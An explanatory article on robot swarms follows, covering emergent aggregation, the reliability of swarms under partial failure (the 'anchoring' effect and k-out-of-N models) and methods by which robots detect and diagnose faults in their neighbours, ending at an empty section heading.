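# Self-diagnosis, self-healing and self-replication in robot swarms: how they work and what makes them safe or unsafe

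## Robot swarms and the reasons for leaving repair to them

A robot swarm is a group of robots with no central controller, whose joint behaviour arises as each robot reacts to its own sensors and to messages from its neighbours. Engineers borrowed the idea from social insects. In *Hive hopes*, a late-2000s article in The Engineer, the roboticist Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory explained that an ant colony has no hierarchy and no "brain-ant" directing the others. He argued that a large group of simple robots should carry on when some break down, perhaps more slowly, whereas the failure of one complicated, expensive robot ends the job.

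Researchers would like to send robot swarms to places that people cannot easily enter, where nobody will be available to fix a broken robot, so they have worked on ways for a swarm to maintain itself. In self-diagnosis, the robots detect that one of them is faulty and identify what is wrong with it. In self-healing, the swarm restores a lost function of a robot, or of the swarm, without outside help. In self-replication, a machine builds another working machine of its own kind, which may be able to do the same; only a few laboratory projects have tried this. Most of the safety problems arise because these functions take over work that an engineer would otherwise do and check.

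### A simple rule and the behaviour it produces

Many groups of robots are not swarms. In a large warehouse, a central planner may route hundreds of mobile robots. In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) class such fleets as centralised multi-robot systems, which depend on communication across the whole group and coordinate efficiently in ways engineers can verify. A swarm gives up some of that efficiency and verifiability to be more robust when the link to the centre fails.

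In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compare a flock of starlings with a light show in which drones form the picture of a bird. The two can look alike from the outside. Engineers tend to call both of them swarms, while biologists and psychologists tend not to count the light show as one. Vega and Nowzari argue that whether a group is a swarm depends on the process behind its pattern, not on the pattern alone.

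*Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, by Gauci, Chen and colleagues, shows the process at work in very simple robots. The experiment used e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about 7.4 cm across, which had no memory, exchanged no messages and did no arithmetic. Each had one forward-facing sensor that gave a single bit of information, indicating whether another robot was in its line of sight. When no robot was in view, an e-puck drove backwards with its left wheel at 70% of full speed and its right wheel at 100%. Because the wheels are 5.1 cm apart, it moved in a circle with a radius of about 14 cm. When another robot was in view, it turned on the spot.

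The robots gather even though the rule contains no instruction to do so. Each robot drives in a circle whose centre lies at a fixed distance and angle from its body. When the robot turns on the spot, that centre swings towards the neighbour in view, so the next stretch of driving brings the two robots closer together. In 30 trials with 40 real e-pucks, 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster, and the same rule gathered 1,000 robots in simulation. The team found the rule by searching over possible wheel speeds and keeping the best, rather than by reasoning about clusters.

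The gathering is an emergent behaviour, which means that the group produces it through interaction and nobody programmed it into any single robot. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of emergence, as Vega and Nowzari point out, and some tie the word to the observer's surprise. That surprise is a problem for engineers. They want a swarm that can adapt to unknown surroundings and still behave predictably, but these two aims conflict.

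The e-puck rule shows how hard such prediction can be. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, sorted every possible rule of this one-sensor type into 36 categories and proved that none gathers the robots for every swarm size and starting position. The rule that Gauci and colleagues chose fails, for example, when the robots start in pairs, back to back. Neither robot in a pair sees another, so both try to reverse and block each other permanently. Even the original proof for two robots had a gap, because two e-pucks can drive round the same circle forever without seeing each other.

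The impossibility proof assumes perfect sensors and wheels that never slip, and a little noise can shake real robots out of such a deadlock. But Steinberg and Solovey also showed that, for some types of rule, robots placed at random have a real chance of starting in one of the bad positions. The experiments are compatible with the proof, because the rule usually works and thirty successful trials could not have established that it always does.

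### Faults, failures and what comes after them

*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) distinguishes a fault, which is a root cause such as dirt on a motor, from a failure, which is the resulting inability to do a job such as driving. A fault can be present long before any failure follows. In O'Keeffe's simulation of small wheeled robots, a motor in perfect condition draws 75% of its maximum power. When the motor has lost a fifth of its condition, it draws about 96%, but by O'Keeffe's formula the robot still reaches roughly 95% of its top speed, so anyone watching only its movement would notice very little. Once the motor has lost half its condition, it has no power in reserve and the robot's speed has halved.

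A partially failed robot loses one function but keeps others, so it continues to influence its neighbours. The standard example is a robot with jammed wheels and a working radio. It cannot move, but every robot that steers by its signals still treats it as a member of the group. O'Keeffe cites earlier research in which such robots significantly degraded the performance of a whole swarm, which weakens the simple argument that there is safety in numbers.

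The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time a robot works before it fails. At the same MTBF, a larger swarm has more frequent failures. If each of 100 robots runs for an average of 100 hours between failures, the swarm can expect about one failure an hour. O'Keeffe adds that if every robot is heading towards failure, each one is always somewhere between new and broken, so someone has to choose the point at which it counts as faulty. Setting that point too late leaves badly impaired robots in the field, while setting it too early repeatedly interrupts robots that could have kept working.

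A swarm handles a fault in three steps. Fault detection is noticing that a robot is not behaving as it should, and fault diagnosis is finding out which fault it has. Recovery is the response, which may be repair, replacement, isolation, shutdown or regrouping. With the dirty motor, the swarm might detect the fault by noticing that one robot draws more power than its neighbours at the same speed. Diagnosis would trace this to the motor and rule out other causes, such as a steep floor. Recovery might be a trip back to base for cleaning.

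Some systems repair faults without diagnosing them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that are a fleet rather than a swarm because cloud software coordinates them. When a robot's control process crashes, the software detects that the process has stopped responding, retires it and launches a new one at the same station. In one run, a robot lost the link to the motion sensor in its base at 11:24 and was working again at 11:37, after an 11-minute restart, while the others kept working. A restart can clear a software problem or a dropped connection without anyone knowing the cause, but it can't fix a physical fault such as a dirty motor.

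Physical faults leave harder choices, and O'Keeffe describes the limits of each. The swarm can shut a faulty robot down and abandon it. This is feasible today and stops the robot from misleading its neighbours, but the swarm shrinks each time and may fall below the number its task requires. Healthy robots can sometimes change their own behaviour to work around a broken one, but the fault remains. Other robots might drag or push the faulty robot home, but this is a difficult control problem and many platforms are not capable of it. People can repair or retrieve robots on safe, open ground.

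Self-healing extends this chain by bringing repair inside the swarm, so that the swarm recovers lost function as well as limiting the damage. Self-replication would extend it further, since the swarm could make a new robot instead of restoring an old one or calling up a spare. Replication could therefore take the swarm past its original size, which repair cannot do, with no limit on its numbers unless the designers build one in.

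### Where the repairer cannot go

The obstacles to human repair differ between hazardous places. Radiation limits the time a technician can spend near damaged nuclear equipment. In the deep sea, pressure keeps people out and water blocks most radio. In mines and caves, winding passages cut off communication with the surface, and Zhou and Hunt treat this loss of contact as something to expect and plan for in underground missions. After a disaster, buildings may be unsafe and communication networks down. In space, distance alone rules out human repair.

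Robot swarms have far more intended uses than actual ones. Winfield told The Engineer that swarms would suit mining, surveying, and search and rescue, because each involves finding and acting on things scattered over an area. Winfield was then working on Symbrion, a European project whose long-term aim was disaster relief. Thousands of robots would look for survivors, and when they found them, some would deliver first aid, others would clear rubble, and others would form a communication chain to the outside. The project also planned an artificial immune response that would let the group neutralise a robot that had gone wrong.

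Space agencies have thought longest about repair without people. *Swarm Technology at NASA*, by Vassev, Sterritt and colleagues, describes a concept called ANTS (Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm), one version of which would send a thousand tiny spacecraft to the asteroid belt. The group would have leaders, called rulers, so it would be a swarm in a looser sense than an ant colony is. Each worker craft would regularly send its ruler a "pulse-beat" message with its state of health, so the ruler could tell when a worker had failed. A damaged craft would normally repair itself, with help from others if necessary.

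The plan also covered craft not worth repairing. Such a craft might take on another role or fly beside its replacement as a shield against impacts. One that could no longer move would have to leave the swarm to prevent collisions. ANTS remained a concept, and Vassev and colleagues conceded that the verification methods of their day could not cover a system with so many possible states.

A much smaller project, NASA's CADRE mission (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration), is close to flying. It will put three rovers, each the size of a carry-on bag, on the Moon for about two weeks of mapping. Infobae's *Cómo son los robots autónomos que enviará la NASA a la Luna* (2026) notes that the surface there reaches 140 °C by day and −171 °C at night. Onboard software schedules the rovers' work and sleep to protect their electronics. According to Kanjumba's *Exploring the Moon will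 require rovers that can think for themselves* (2026), the rovers will elect a leader, assign their own tasks and redraw their plans when one of them runs low on charge. Three rovers with a leader are hardly a swarm, but the mission will test the same kind of self-management. Kanjumba gave the launch date as late 2026, but Astrospace.it's *La missione IM* has since put it in 2027.

### Four meanings of "without human intervention"

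These projects are often described as autonomous or as working without human intervention. The phrase covers four conditions, and a system can meet one without the others.

- No human steers. The robots choose their own movements, as the CADRE rovers will.
- No human repairs. The swarm has to restore lost functions itself, or do without them.
- No human approves. The robots act on a decision, for instance to shut down a neighbour that they have judged faulty, before any person has agreed to it.
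- No human can intervene. People may want to correct or stop the swarm, but they have no working means of doing so.

People can sometimes still repair robots that operate without human control. In O'Keeffe's simulations, no one steers the robots or approves the diagnosis that one is faulty, but a robot with a worn motor drives itself back to a base where people or robotic arms can service it. The ANTS spacecraft, by contrast, would have had no human to repair them, and often no one to approve the sacrifice of a damaged craft.

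When a swarm acts without approval, it matters most for safety that people can still reach it, because they can undo a bad decision afterwards. Contact may fail because of terrain, as it does underground, because the operator is tired or distracted, or because the ground station has lost its link. Zhou and Hunt list all of these as reasons for robots to fall back on local coordination. They also propose that robots should reject central commands when they suspect that an attacker has corrupted the channel. This is sensible protection against hijacking, but a mistaken suspicion could lead the robots to refuse a genuine order to stop.

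### How far practice has come

Robot swarms cannot yet do most of this. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), a review of what holds the field back, found no report of any commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm. Laboratories mostly use small, cheap robots with noisy sensors and unreliable motors, and they simplify the tasks to match. In foraging experiments, where robots are supposed to collect objects and bring them home, they typically carry nothing. Robots that cannot pick up objects are far from being able to replace a part on another robot. The review adds that researchers often assume their swarms are fault-tolerant without verifying it, and that uncertainty about how swarms behave makes regulators reluctant.

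O'Keeffe writes that the platforms available in 2025 were "broadly unable" to repair themselves or other failed robots in the field. Repair would require extra parts, actuators and control software on every robot, which would be too expensive for many applications, and low cost per robot is much of the reason for using a swarm. Restarting software, shutting down a faulty robot and regrouping around the loss are feasible. Mechanical repair by the swarm itself is mostly a research aim, and self-replication remains confined to the laboratory.

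Each step towards that aim raises safety questions. A swarm may diagnose the wrong robot as faulty, make a repair that creates a new hazard or, if it can copy itself, fail to stop copying. People need to know whether they could notice such a failure in time to halt it, and how to check the swarm beforehand when no single robot's program specifies the group's behaviour.

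## Does having many robots make a swarm reliable?

A swarm that could keep working despite losing robots would have little need to diagnose or repair them. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined whether swarms can do this, and that study and the robot trials that followed in Bristol remain the standard test.

### The argument and its missing premises

The argument for swarm reliability starts from redundancy. A swarm contains many robots of the same kind, so one can stand in for another, and it has no leader or central computer whose loss would stop the rest. Losing a few robots should therefore do little harm, and a larger swarm should be safer still because it has more to spare.

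Winfield and Nembrini started with the simplest mathematical model of swarm reliability, which they then criticised. They assumed that each robot fails during a mission with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *N* robots fail is then *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, so the swarm's reliability is 1 − *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. If each robot has a one in ten chance of failing, a swarm of ten would be lost once in ten billion missions.

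Many swarms do have interchangeable robots and no leader, but that isn't enough to make them reliable. The formula counts the swarm as working as long as one robot runs, but emergent behaviour usually needs some minimum number of robots. The argument is also based on the assumption that a broken robot does no harm beyond leaving its own share of the work undone. Recovery time is missing from it too. If a swarm needs an hour to recover from each failure and failures arrive every ten minutes, new ones will occur before it has recovered from the last.

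### Six ways for a robot to fail

Winfield and Nembrini studied a swarm meant to find a target marked by a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with another, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours can still hear that robot. If too few can, it turns round, because it is probably leaving the swarm. This rule alone keeps the group together. Robots that can sense the beacon turn round more readily than the rest, which moves the whole swarm towards the beacon.

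They then applied failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method in which analysts list the ways a part can fail and work out what each failure does to the whole system. They listed six hazards, each affecting one robot or a few.

| Hazard | What fails | Worst effect on the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Motors | Serious: the robot holds the swarm back |
| H2 | Communications | Minor: the robot wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle |
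| H3 | Avoidance sensors | Minor: the robot may hit obstacles or the target |
| H4 | Beacon sensor | Negligible |
| H5 | Control system | Serious at worst: the robot stops or spins on the spot, as in H1 |
| H6 | Everything | None beyond the loss of the robot |

Winfield and Nembrini checked each hazard against five behaviours: staying together, keeping up a radio network, moving to the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect and nine had a minor one. The six serious cases all involved motor or control failure while the swarm was trying to move.

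Total failure of a robot harmed the swarm least. A robot without power sends no messages, so the others steer around it like any other obstacle. A robot whose motors have failed but whose radio still works remains a member of the swarm, so when its neighbours move away and lose contact with it, their program turns them back. The rule that keeps the swarm together therefore also holds it near a robot that cannot move, an effect Winfield and Nembrini called anchoring.

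Winfield and Nembrini's ratings rest on reasoning and simulation, and they apply when fewer than about 5% of the robots are faulty. On that basis, they judged swarms to be robust and wrote that the approach provides fault tolerance without extra design work. They made an exception for partial failure, and wanted designers to build in measures against it.

They also tried a formula in which a single anchoring robot defeats the swarm, while complete failures defeat it only if every robot fails. If each robot has a 10% chance of failing completely and a 0.1% chance of becoming an anchor, reliability peaks at about 99.6% with three or four robots and falls to about 90% with 100. Winfield and Nembrini warned against taking the optimum literally, since a swarm that small could not produce the behaviours they wanted. The reason for the decline is still sound. A few spare robots make total loss very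 unlikely, and every robot after that mainly adds another chance of an anchor.

### Ten robots and a beacon

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Bjerknes and Winfield measured anchoring on ten real e-pucks, the robots used in the aggregation experiment. Every robot flashed an infrared signal instead of using radio. A robot that had not needed to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turned towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimated from the flashes around it.

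Each robot could also detect whether the beacon was shining on it, though not where the beacon was. Robots at the front shaded those behind. The lit robots kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than the shaded ones did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon at about 12 cm a minute. One robot cannot do this, and the trials suggested that at least five are needed.

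Bjerknes and Winfield then made robots fail either completely, so that the robot went dead, or partially, so that its motors stopped but its infrared signals continued. They ran each condition ten times and timed how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear. They called this "self-repair", although the swarm leaves the broken robot behind without repairing it.

| Failure | Mean time to escape |
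|---|---|
| Baseline: the failed robot does not slow the swarm | 328 s |
| One complete failure | 387 s |
| Two complete failures | 453 s |
| One partial failure | 879 s |
| Two partial failures | 1279 s; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is well within the spread between runs, so the true delay may be close to zero. One robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked more than doubled the escape time. The swarm always escaped eventually, but a healthy robot sometimes stayed behind, circling the broken one. With two partially failed robots, the swarm broke down completely in four runs and left up to three healthy robots behind in the other six. The mean escape time of 1279 seconds understates the harm because it excludes the four runs in which the swarm never escaped.

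An ordinary flat battery can cause this kind of partial failure. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) let four e-pucks drive until their batteries could no longer turn the wheels. The robots kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes, so a robot with a flat battery can act as an anchor for longer than the swarm took, on average, to escape from one.

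The same team simulated the beacon task with ten robots and cut the power of some of them so that they could signal but not move. Without failures, the swarm reached the beacon in about 600 seconds. With one failure it took about 700 seconds and with two about 850. With three, it stopped around the broken robots and did not reach the beacon within the 1000-second run. The simulated swarm coped better with two failures than the real one had, which is a reason to be cautious about results that come only from simulation.

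### Why a larger swarm can do worse

To find out whether more robots would help, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard reliability model, the *k*-out-of-*N* system. It describes a system of *N* parts that works as long as at least *k* of them work. If each robot has the same MTBF and fails independently, the chance that it is still working after time *t* is *r*, and the chance that the swarm is still working is a sum over every acceptable number of survivors:

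$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, r^{\,i}\,(1-r)^{N-i}, \qquad r = e^{-t/\mathrm{MTBF}}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *i* robots survive. The binomial coefficient counts the ways of choosing which ones do.

Bjerknes and Winfield had no systematic failure data for e-pucks. They took an MTBF of eight hours from a study of 13 robots by other makers, and suspected that their own robots failed more often. They first set *k* at five, the minimum number of robots needed for the behaviour to appear. With ten robots, the formula gives a 99.5% chance that at least five are still working after 100 minutes, about 92% after 200 minutes and 29% after eight hours. This version ignores anchoring because it treats every failed robot as gone.

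Bjerknes and Winfield's fuller model includes the time the swarm needs to escape. In this task, larger swarms move more slowly, with speed inversely proportional to the square root of *N*. Their diameter grows as the square root of *N*. A failed robot is on average half a diameter from the rear edge, so the time to leave it behind is half the diameter divided by the speed, which is proportional to *N*. Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape one partial failure, or 87.9 seconds for each robot in the swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield set *k* to 90% of *N* because swarms of ten had always survived one anchor but had not always survived two.

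A swarm of ten robots takes 879 seconds to escape, and each robot has a 0.970 chance of working for that long. The swarm can lose one robot and still escape. The chance that it loses none is 0.970 to the tenth power, or 0.737, and the chance that it loses exactly one is 0.228, so the chance that it loses at most one is 0.965. The other rows below use the same calculation for larger swarms.

| Robots | Time to escape one anchor | Average time between failures in the swarm | Losses tolerated | Chance of staying within them during one escape |
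|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 48 min | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 24 min | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 12 min | 4 | 0.51 |

A swarm of ten robots usually has time to recover from one failure before the next. At around 18 robots, the recovery time equals the time until the next failure, and in larger swarms the next failure tends to come before the swarm has recovered. A swarm of 40 would lose between four and five other robots on average during a single recovery, but it can tolerate losing only four. The number of robots that fail during a recovery grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to recover. The number it can tolerate losing grows only in proportion to its size, so under this model a large enough swarm would never get moving.

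These numbers are extrapolated a long way from ten robots doing one task. Bjerknes and Winfield had no trials with larger swarms in which robots failed, and they said the 10% allowance might not hold for larger swarms. Their geometry explains how long a swarm needs to travel clear of a broken robot, but the extra delay from the robot's pull may not grow with swarm size in the same way. They also assumed that every failure is of the anchoring kind, which makes the model pessimistic, but each probability covers only one escape, and a long mission would include many. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than the figure of 0.51. Formal proof can avoid the need to extrapolate, and *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a method by Kouvaros and Lomuscio for finding what ratio of faulty robots a related algorithm can tolerate.

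### Later tests of partial failure

In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots the size of young locusts, which steer by sight and try to keep a set distance from each neighbour. They fixed up to 20% of the robots in place and measured how well the healthy ones lined up in a common direction. As the share of stuck robots rose, the healthy ones took longer to line up or failed to, because they clustered round the stuck ones. At the same percentage of failures, larger swarms appeared to degrade more easily.

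This supports the Bristol result with a different steering method and different simulated robots. It also suggests that a fixed allowance of 10% may be too generous for large swarms. However, some of the difference may come from size alone, because with an idealised version of the same steering method, larger swarms lined up more slowly and ended up less orderly even when every robot worked.

Robots can also do harm by reporting wrong data. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, simulated 200 robots that held a formation by using position data passed down from a leader. The data was sometimes wrong, because each robot had a 10% chance of a fault every second. Without countermeasures, almost no robot was still in its place after 25 seconds. The fault rate was very high, and a formation with a leader is a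 swarm only in a loose sense. Still, having 200 robots gave no protection, because each one passed its errors on to those that depended on it.

### Tasks that tolerate losses

Defenders of swarm robustness can reply that moving as one body towards a beacon is an unusually fragile task. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguished teamwork, in which robots must interact to produce the result, from parallel work, in which any robot could do the job alone and others only speed it up. They claimed that their *k*-out-of-*N* approach applies to teamwork, but foraging is usually parallel work.

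Trials with real robots give some support to this reply. *A Self-Guided Approach for Navigation in a Minimalistic Foraging Robotic Swarm* (2021) describes trials in which 35 small robots moved back and forth between two regions. In every trial some robots failed without noticeably affecting the group, though the trials were meant as a qualitative check. In a simulated patrol described in *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026), the remaining robots divided the area among themselves again after failures and kept patrolling.

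O'Keeffe provides the most useful comparison, because the same simulated robots forage under easy and difficult conditions. Before testing any remedy, O'Keeffe let motor or sensor faults develop in 20%, 40% or 60% of the robots. Most affected robots had failed fully about five minutes into a 15-minute run. In the easier version, each robot knows its own position. In the harder one, a robot can locate itself only through a chain of other robots that reaches back to base, and it stops when the chain breaks. The arena is either open or divided by three corridors, each 2 m wide. The table gives the median number of items each healthy robot collected when the faults were in the motors.

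| Setting | Robots | No faults | 20% faulty | 60% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, position known | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Open, position known | 20 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Open, chain to base | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Open, chain to base | 20 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Corridors, position known | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Corridors, position known | 20 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Corridors, chain to base | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Corridors, chain to base | 20 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

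In the open arena, the healthy robots worked as well as before, even when more than half of the swarm had broken down. This is real robustness, but the swarm still collected less overall. Each robot with failed motors typically brought home one item, so a swarm of ten with six faulty robots would collect roughly half as much as ten healthy ones.

The corridors and the chain to base did little damage separately. Together, they cut the items collected per healthy robot in a swarm of ten from four to none when only two robots had motor faults. Foraging now required teamwork, so the healthy robots depended on the broken ones. Stuck robots blocked the corridors, and robots that relied on a failed link in the chain could not move. Sensor faults had a similar effect. With 60% of the sensors affected, even the swarm of 20 went from five items per healthy robot to two.

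The last row is also evidence against a simple rule that larger swarms do worse. A swarm of twenty robots kept foraging under motor faults that stopped a swarm of ten, probably because the larger group had spare links for its chain. This fits the *k*-out-of-*N* model without escape time, which predicts that a swarm tolerates losses better when it has more robots than the minimum it needs.

Having more robots also helps when a swarm votes. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes a swarm that can reach agreement with up to a third of its robots faulty, so 12 robots can tolerate four faulty ones and 48 can tolerate 16. If each robot independently had a one-in-ten chance of being faulty, the smaller group would exceed its limit about four times in a thousand, and the larger one about twice in a million. The robots do not have to move away from a faulty member, so there is no escape time that increases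 with swarm size. They do have to hear from two-thirds of the group, weighted by reputation, and that becomes harder as the swarm grows.

Many demonstrations of robustness use complete failures, which the Bristol work found to be the milder kind. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), researchers shut down real robots by remote control, including the one acting as leader, and the others reorganised themselves. They also simulated heavy losses in a group of 65. These tests do not cover a leader that keeps sending wrong instructions.

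Even a dead robot is harmless only if the others have room to go round it. When O'Keeffe had faulty robots shut down and replaced, the abandoned ones could block the corridors completely, and in the open arena they tended to form clusters. This happened because working robots spent longer near an obstacle while steering round it, so they were more likely to fail there and make it bigger. In most settings, sending failing robots back to base worked at least as well as shutting them down and replacing them.

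### Measuring robustness instead of assuming it

Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, turned the hidden premises into measurable tests. They call a swarm robust to a type of failure if it loses a smaller share of its output than of its robots. They call it fault tolerant if it does better with the failed robots still present than a smaller swarm would without them. A swarm can pass either test for one type of failure and fail it for another, so a claim of robustness has to specify the type of failure and the number of robots affected.

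They tried the measures on a simulated warehouse where 25 robots fetched requested items and delivered 39 in 500 seconds. Robots that could not pick up items, could not communicate, or wrongly signalled that they were in the delivery area made little difference. With two such robots, the swarm delivered between 38 and 41 items, and the small gains are probably noise. Two robots that could pick up items but not deliver them cut the total to 15, whereas a swarm with those two removed delivered 35. The warehouse handled requests in order, so one item stuck on a faulty robot held up every later request. A single such robot had done no measurable harm, so a test with only one faulty robot would have missed the problem.

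Even with no faults, adding more robots to the same warehouse eventually reduced deliveries. Five robots delivered nine items, 100 delivered 74, and 150 delivered 69.

On a fixed budget, a larger swarm needs cheaper or smaller robots, which may break more often. In *Split over n resource sharing problem*, Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of robots covering an area. The robots' total footprint was fixed, so larger groups had smaller robots. The researchers assumed that a lone robot never fails and that the failure rate rises with group size. When it rose slowly, 1,000 robots still did better than one, although small groups eventually fell behind the single robot. When it rose quickly, the single robot overtook groups of every size. Assuming that a lone robot never fails favours the single robot, but the simulation also favours the groups, because a failed robot stops without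 hindering the others.

For the beacon task, Bjerknes and Winfield saw two ways to make larger swarms workable. The first is to build more reliable robots. In their model, tripling the mean time between failures from eight hours to 24 raises the largest swarm that keeps a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70. The second is to have robots detect failed neighbours and stop responding to them, much as an immune system deals with rogue cells. They expected this to be difficult in the cases where it matters most, because a partially failed robot still sends the signals by which the others recognise a working member.

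## Self-diagnosis: how robots notice and name a fault

A swarm must identify a broken robot before it can ignore, avoid or repair it. Every identification method compares what a robot is doing with what it should be doing. The methods differ in whether the suspect robot or its neighbours make the comparison, and in where the standard of normal behaviour comes from.

### Why a broken robot may not report itself

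A robot can measure things about itself that its neighbours cannot see, such as the power its motors draw. In *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) used this in a simulation of five robots digging a tunnel, where dust gradually clogs the motors and digging tools. In their model, the power a clogged part draws roughly doubles before the robot becomes noticeably slower. Each robot therefore records its power draw ten times a second and flags a fault when the median of up to 50 stored readings passes a set limit.

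A robot's normal power draw depends on its job. A robot carrying soil uses more power than an empty one, and turning on one wheel takes a different amount from driving on two. Each robot therefore keeps four records for driving and one for digging. Keeping them separate also helps locate a fault, because a high median in the digging record suggests a problem with the digging tool.

A robot cannot detect some faults without help from other robots. For instance, it cannot measure how far its own signals carry. In the tunnel, the robots locate one another by ultrasound, and each one listens for confirmation that its neighbours have received its signal. If a neighbour within 2 m does not confirm, the robot records a possible fault in its own equipment.

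Other faults disable the self-check or make it unreliable. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) includes the software hang, in which a robot's program freezes and the robot keeps doing whatever it was doing at that moment. The robot cannot detect this fault itself because the program that should do so has stopped. A robot that has lost power cannot send a report, and a robot with a faulty sensor may run its self-check on wrong data.

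In such cases the robot's neighbours have to check it, which researchers call exogenous fault detection. They have less information than the robot itself, because they can only see where it is and how it moves, and receive whatever it transmits.

### Missed flashes, simulations and outliers

An early exogenous method imitated fireflies. As O'Keeffe and colleagues describe it, Christensen and others (2009) gave each robot a light that flashed at regular intervals, and the robots adjusted their timing until they all flashed together. When a robot failed to flash on time, a neighbour treated it as faulty. This works well for a robot that has stopped working completely. But a robot with jammed wheels and a working light would go undetected unless its designers made the flashing depend on the wheels. Robots with this kind of fault did the most damage in the Bristol trials.

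*Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) describes a method that also covers movement. The observing robot simulates what its neighbour should be doing and treats a large discrepancy from the neighbour's actual behaviour as a sign of a fault. Because the standard comes from the simulation, the method doesn't need a majority of healthy robots, but it does need an accurate simulation. Wheels slip and sensors are noisy, so even a healthy robot will gradually depart from its simulated path, and the designer has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

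Khadidos and others (2015) had each robot broadcast its position, sensor readings and motor settings. Its neighbours used their own positions to calculate where it should be, and treated it as faulty if its report contradicted those of several other robots.

Tarapore and others (2017) detected faults without describing normal behaviour in advance. They encoded each robot's behaviour as a short list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a neighbour close by or is moving fast. The method treats behaviour as normal if most robots in the area share it and as a sign of a fault if only a few do, so the standard changes when the swarm changes task. Someone still has to choose suitable features beforehand, and the method assumes that most robots are healthy.

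Most earlier research on fault detection in swarms used only simulation, often with one type of fault or one task. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, tested their outlier method on seven real robots performing three standard swarm tasks, with several kinds of sensor and motor fault. The robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another. Seven robots is a small swarm, but this is some of the best evidence that real robots can detect faults in their neighbours.

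### From noticing a fault to naming it

An outlier method shows that a robot is behaving unusually but not why. To repair the robot rather than abandon it, the swarm must know the cause, because a frozen program needs a restart and a broken motor needs a new part. O'Keeffe and colleagues argued in 2018 that long missions need diagnosis because a swarm in a dangerous place cannot always get replacements.

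They simulated marXbots, two-wheeled robots 17 cm across, and gave them six kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Software hang | Repeats the action it was performing when its program froze |
| Power failure | Stops and no longer responds |
| Complete sensor failure | Detects no neighbours, obstacles or lights |
| Complete motor failure | Stands still or turns on the spot, because one wheel has stopped |
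| Partial motor failure | Drives with one wheel limited to half speed |
| Partial sensor failure | Detects only what lies within 60° either side of its heading |

They described each robot's behaviour with six yes-or-no features:

- another robot is within about 1 m;
- another robot is within about 30 cm;
- the robot is moving at more than 80% of its top speed of 5 cm a second;
- it is moving at more than 20% of its top speed;
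- it is turning at more than 40% of its fastest rate;
- its software has stopped responding, which a timer inside the robot detects.

Different faults produce different patterns of test results. If one wheel can reach only half speed while the other runs at full speed, the robot's centre moves at 75% of top speed, so the robot fails the 80% test and passes the 20% test. A robot without power fails both and does not turn. A robot with one dead motor also stands still at times, so a single pattern cannot always distinguish a dead motor from a loss of power, and the swarm needs a way to test the suspect robot.

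When the fault is unfamiliar, the system runs six programmed diagnostic tests on the robot to isolate the cause. In earlier work on robot teams, a faulty robot similarly performed a series of test manoeuvres, and a trained model estimated the fault from how well it performed them. The last check on a diagnosis comes after the repair for the suspected fault. If the robot then works normally, the diagnosis was probably right.

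The system then stores the robot's pattern of features with the cause. When another robot later shows a statistically similar pattern, the system reuses the earlier diagnosis. O'Keeffe and colleagues modelled this on the immune system, which keeps a few cells that fought an infection so that it can respond faster the next time. Speed matters because the swarm has one fewer robot available during a test, and another fault could leave too few for the task.

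In the 2018 version, the tests can give a wrong answer. This makes the simulation more realistic and shows a weakness of learning from past cases, since a wrong label in the memory could be applied to later robots with similar symptoms. The system still made the swarm more tolerant of the faults O'Keeffe and colleagues tried, including in the beacon task that had revealed the anchoring problem.

*Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2019) reported gains in fault tolerance in simulation and on real robots, and O'Keeffe and Millard published a further hardware validation in 2023. They noted that the approach deals with faults only after they appear and assumes that robots can repair each other in the field, which existing platforms mostly cannot do.

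### An artificial immune system for gradual wear

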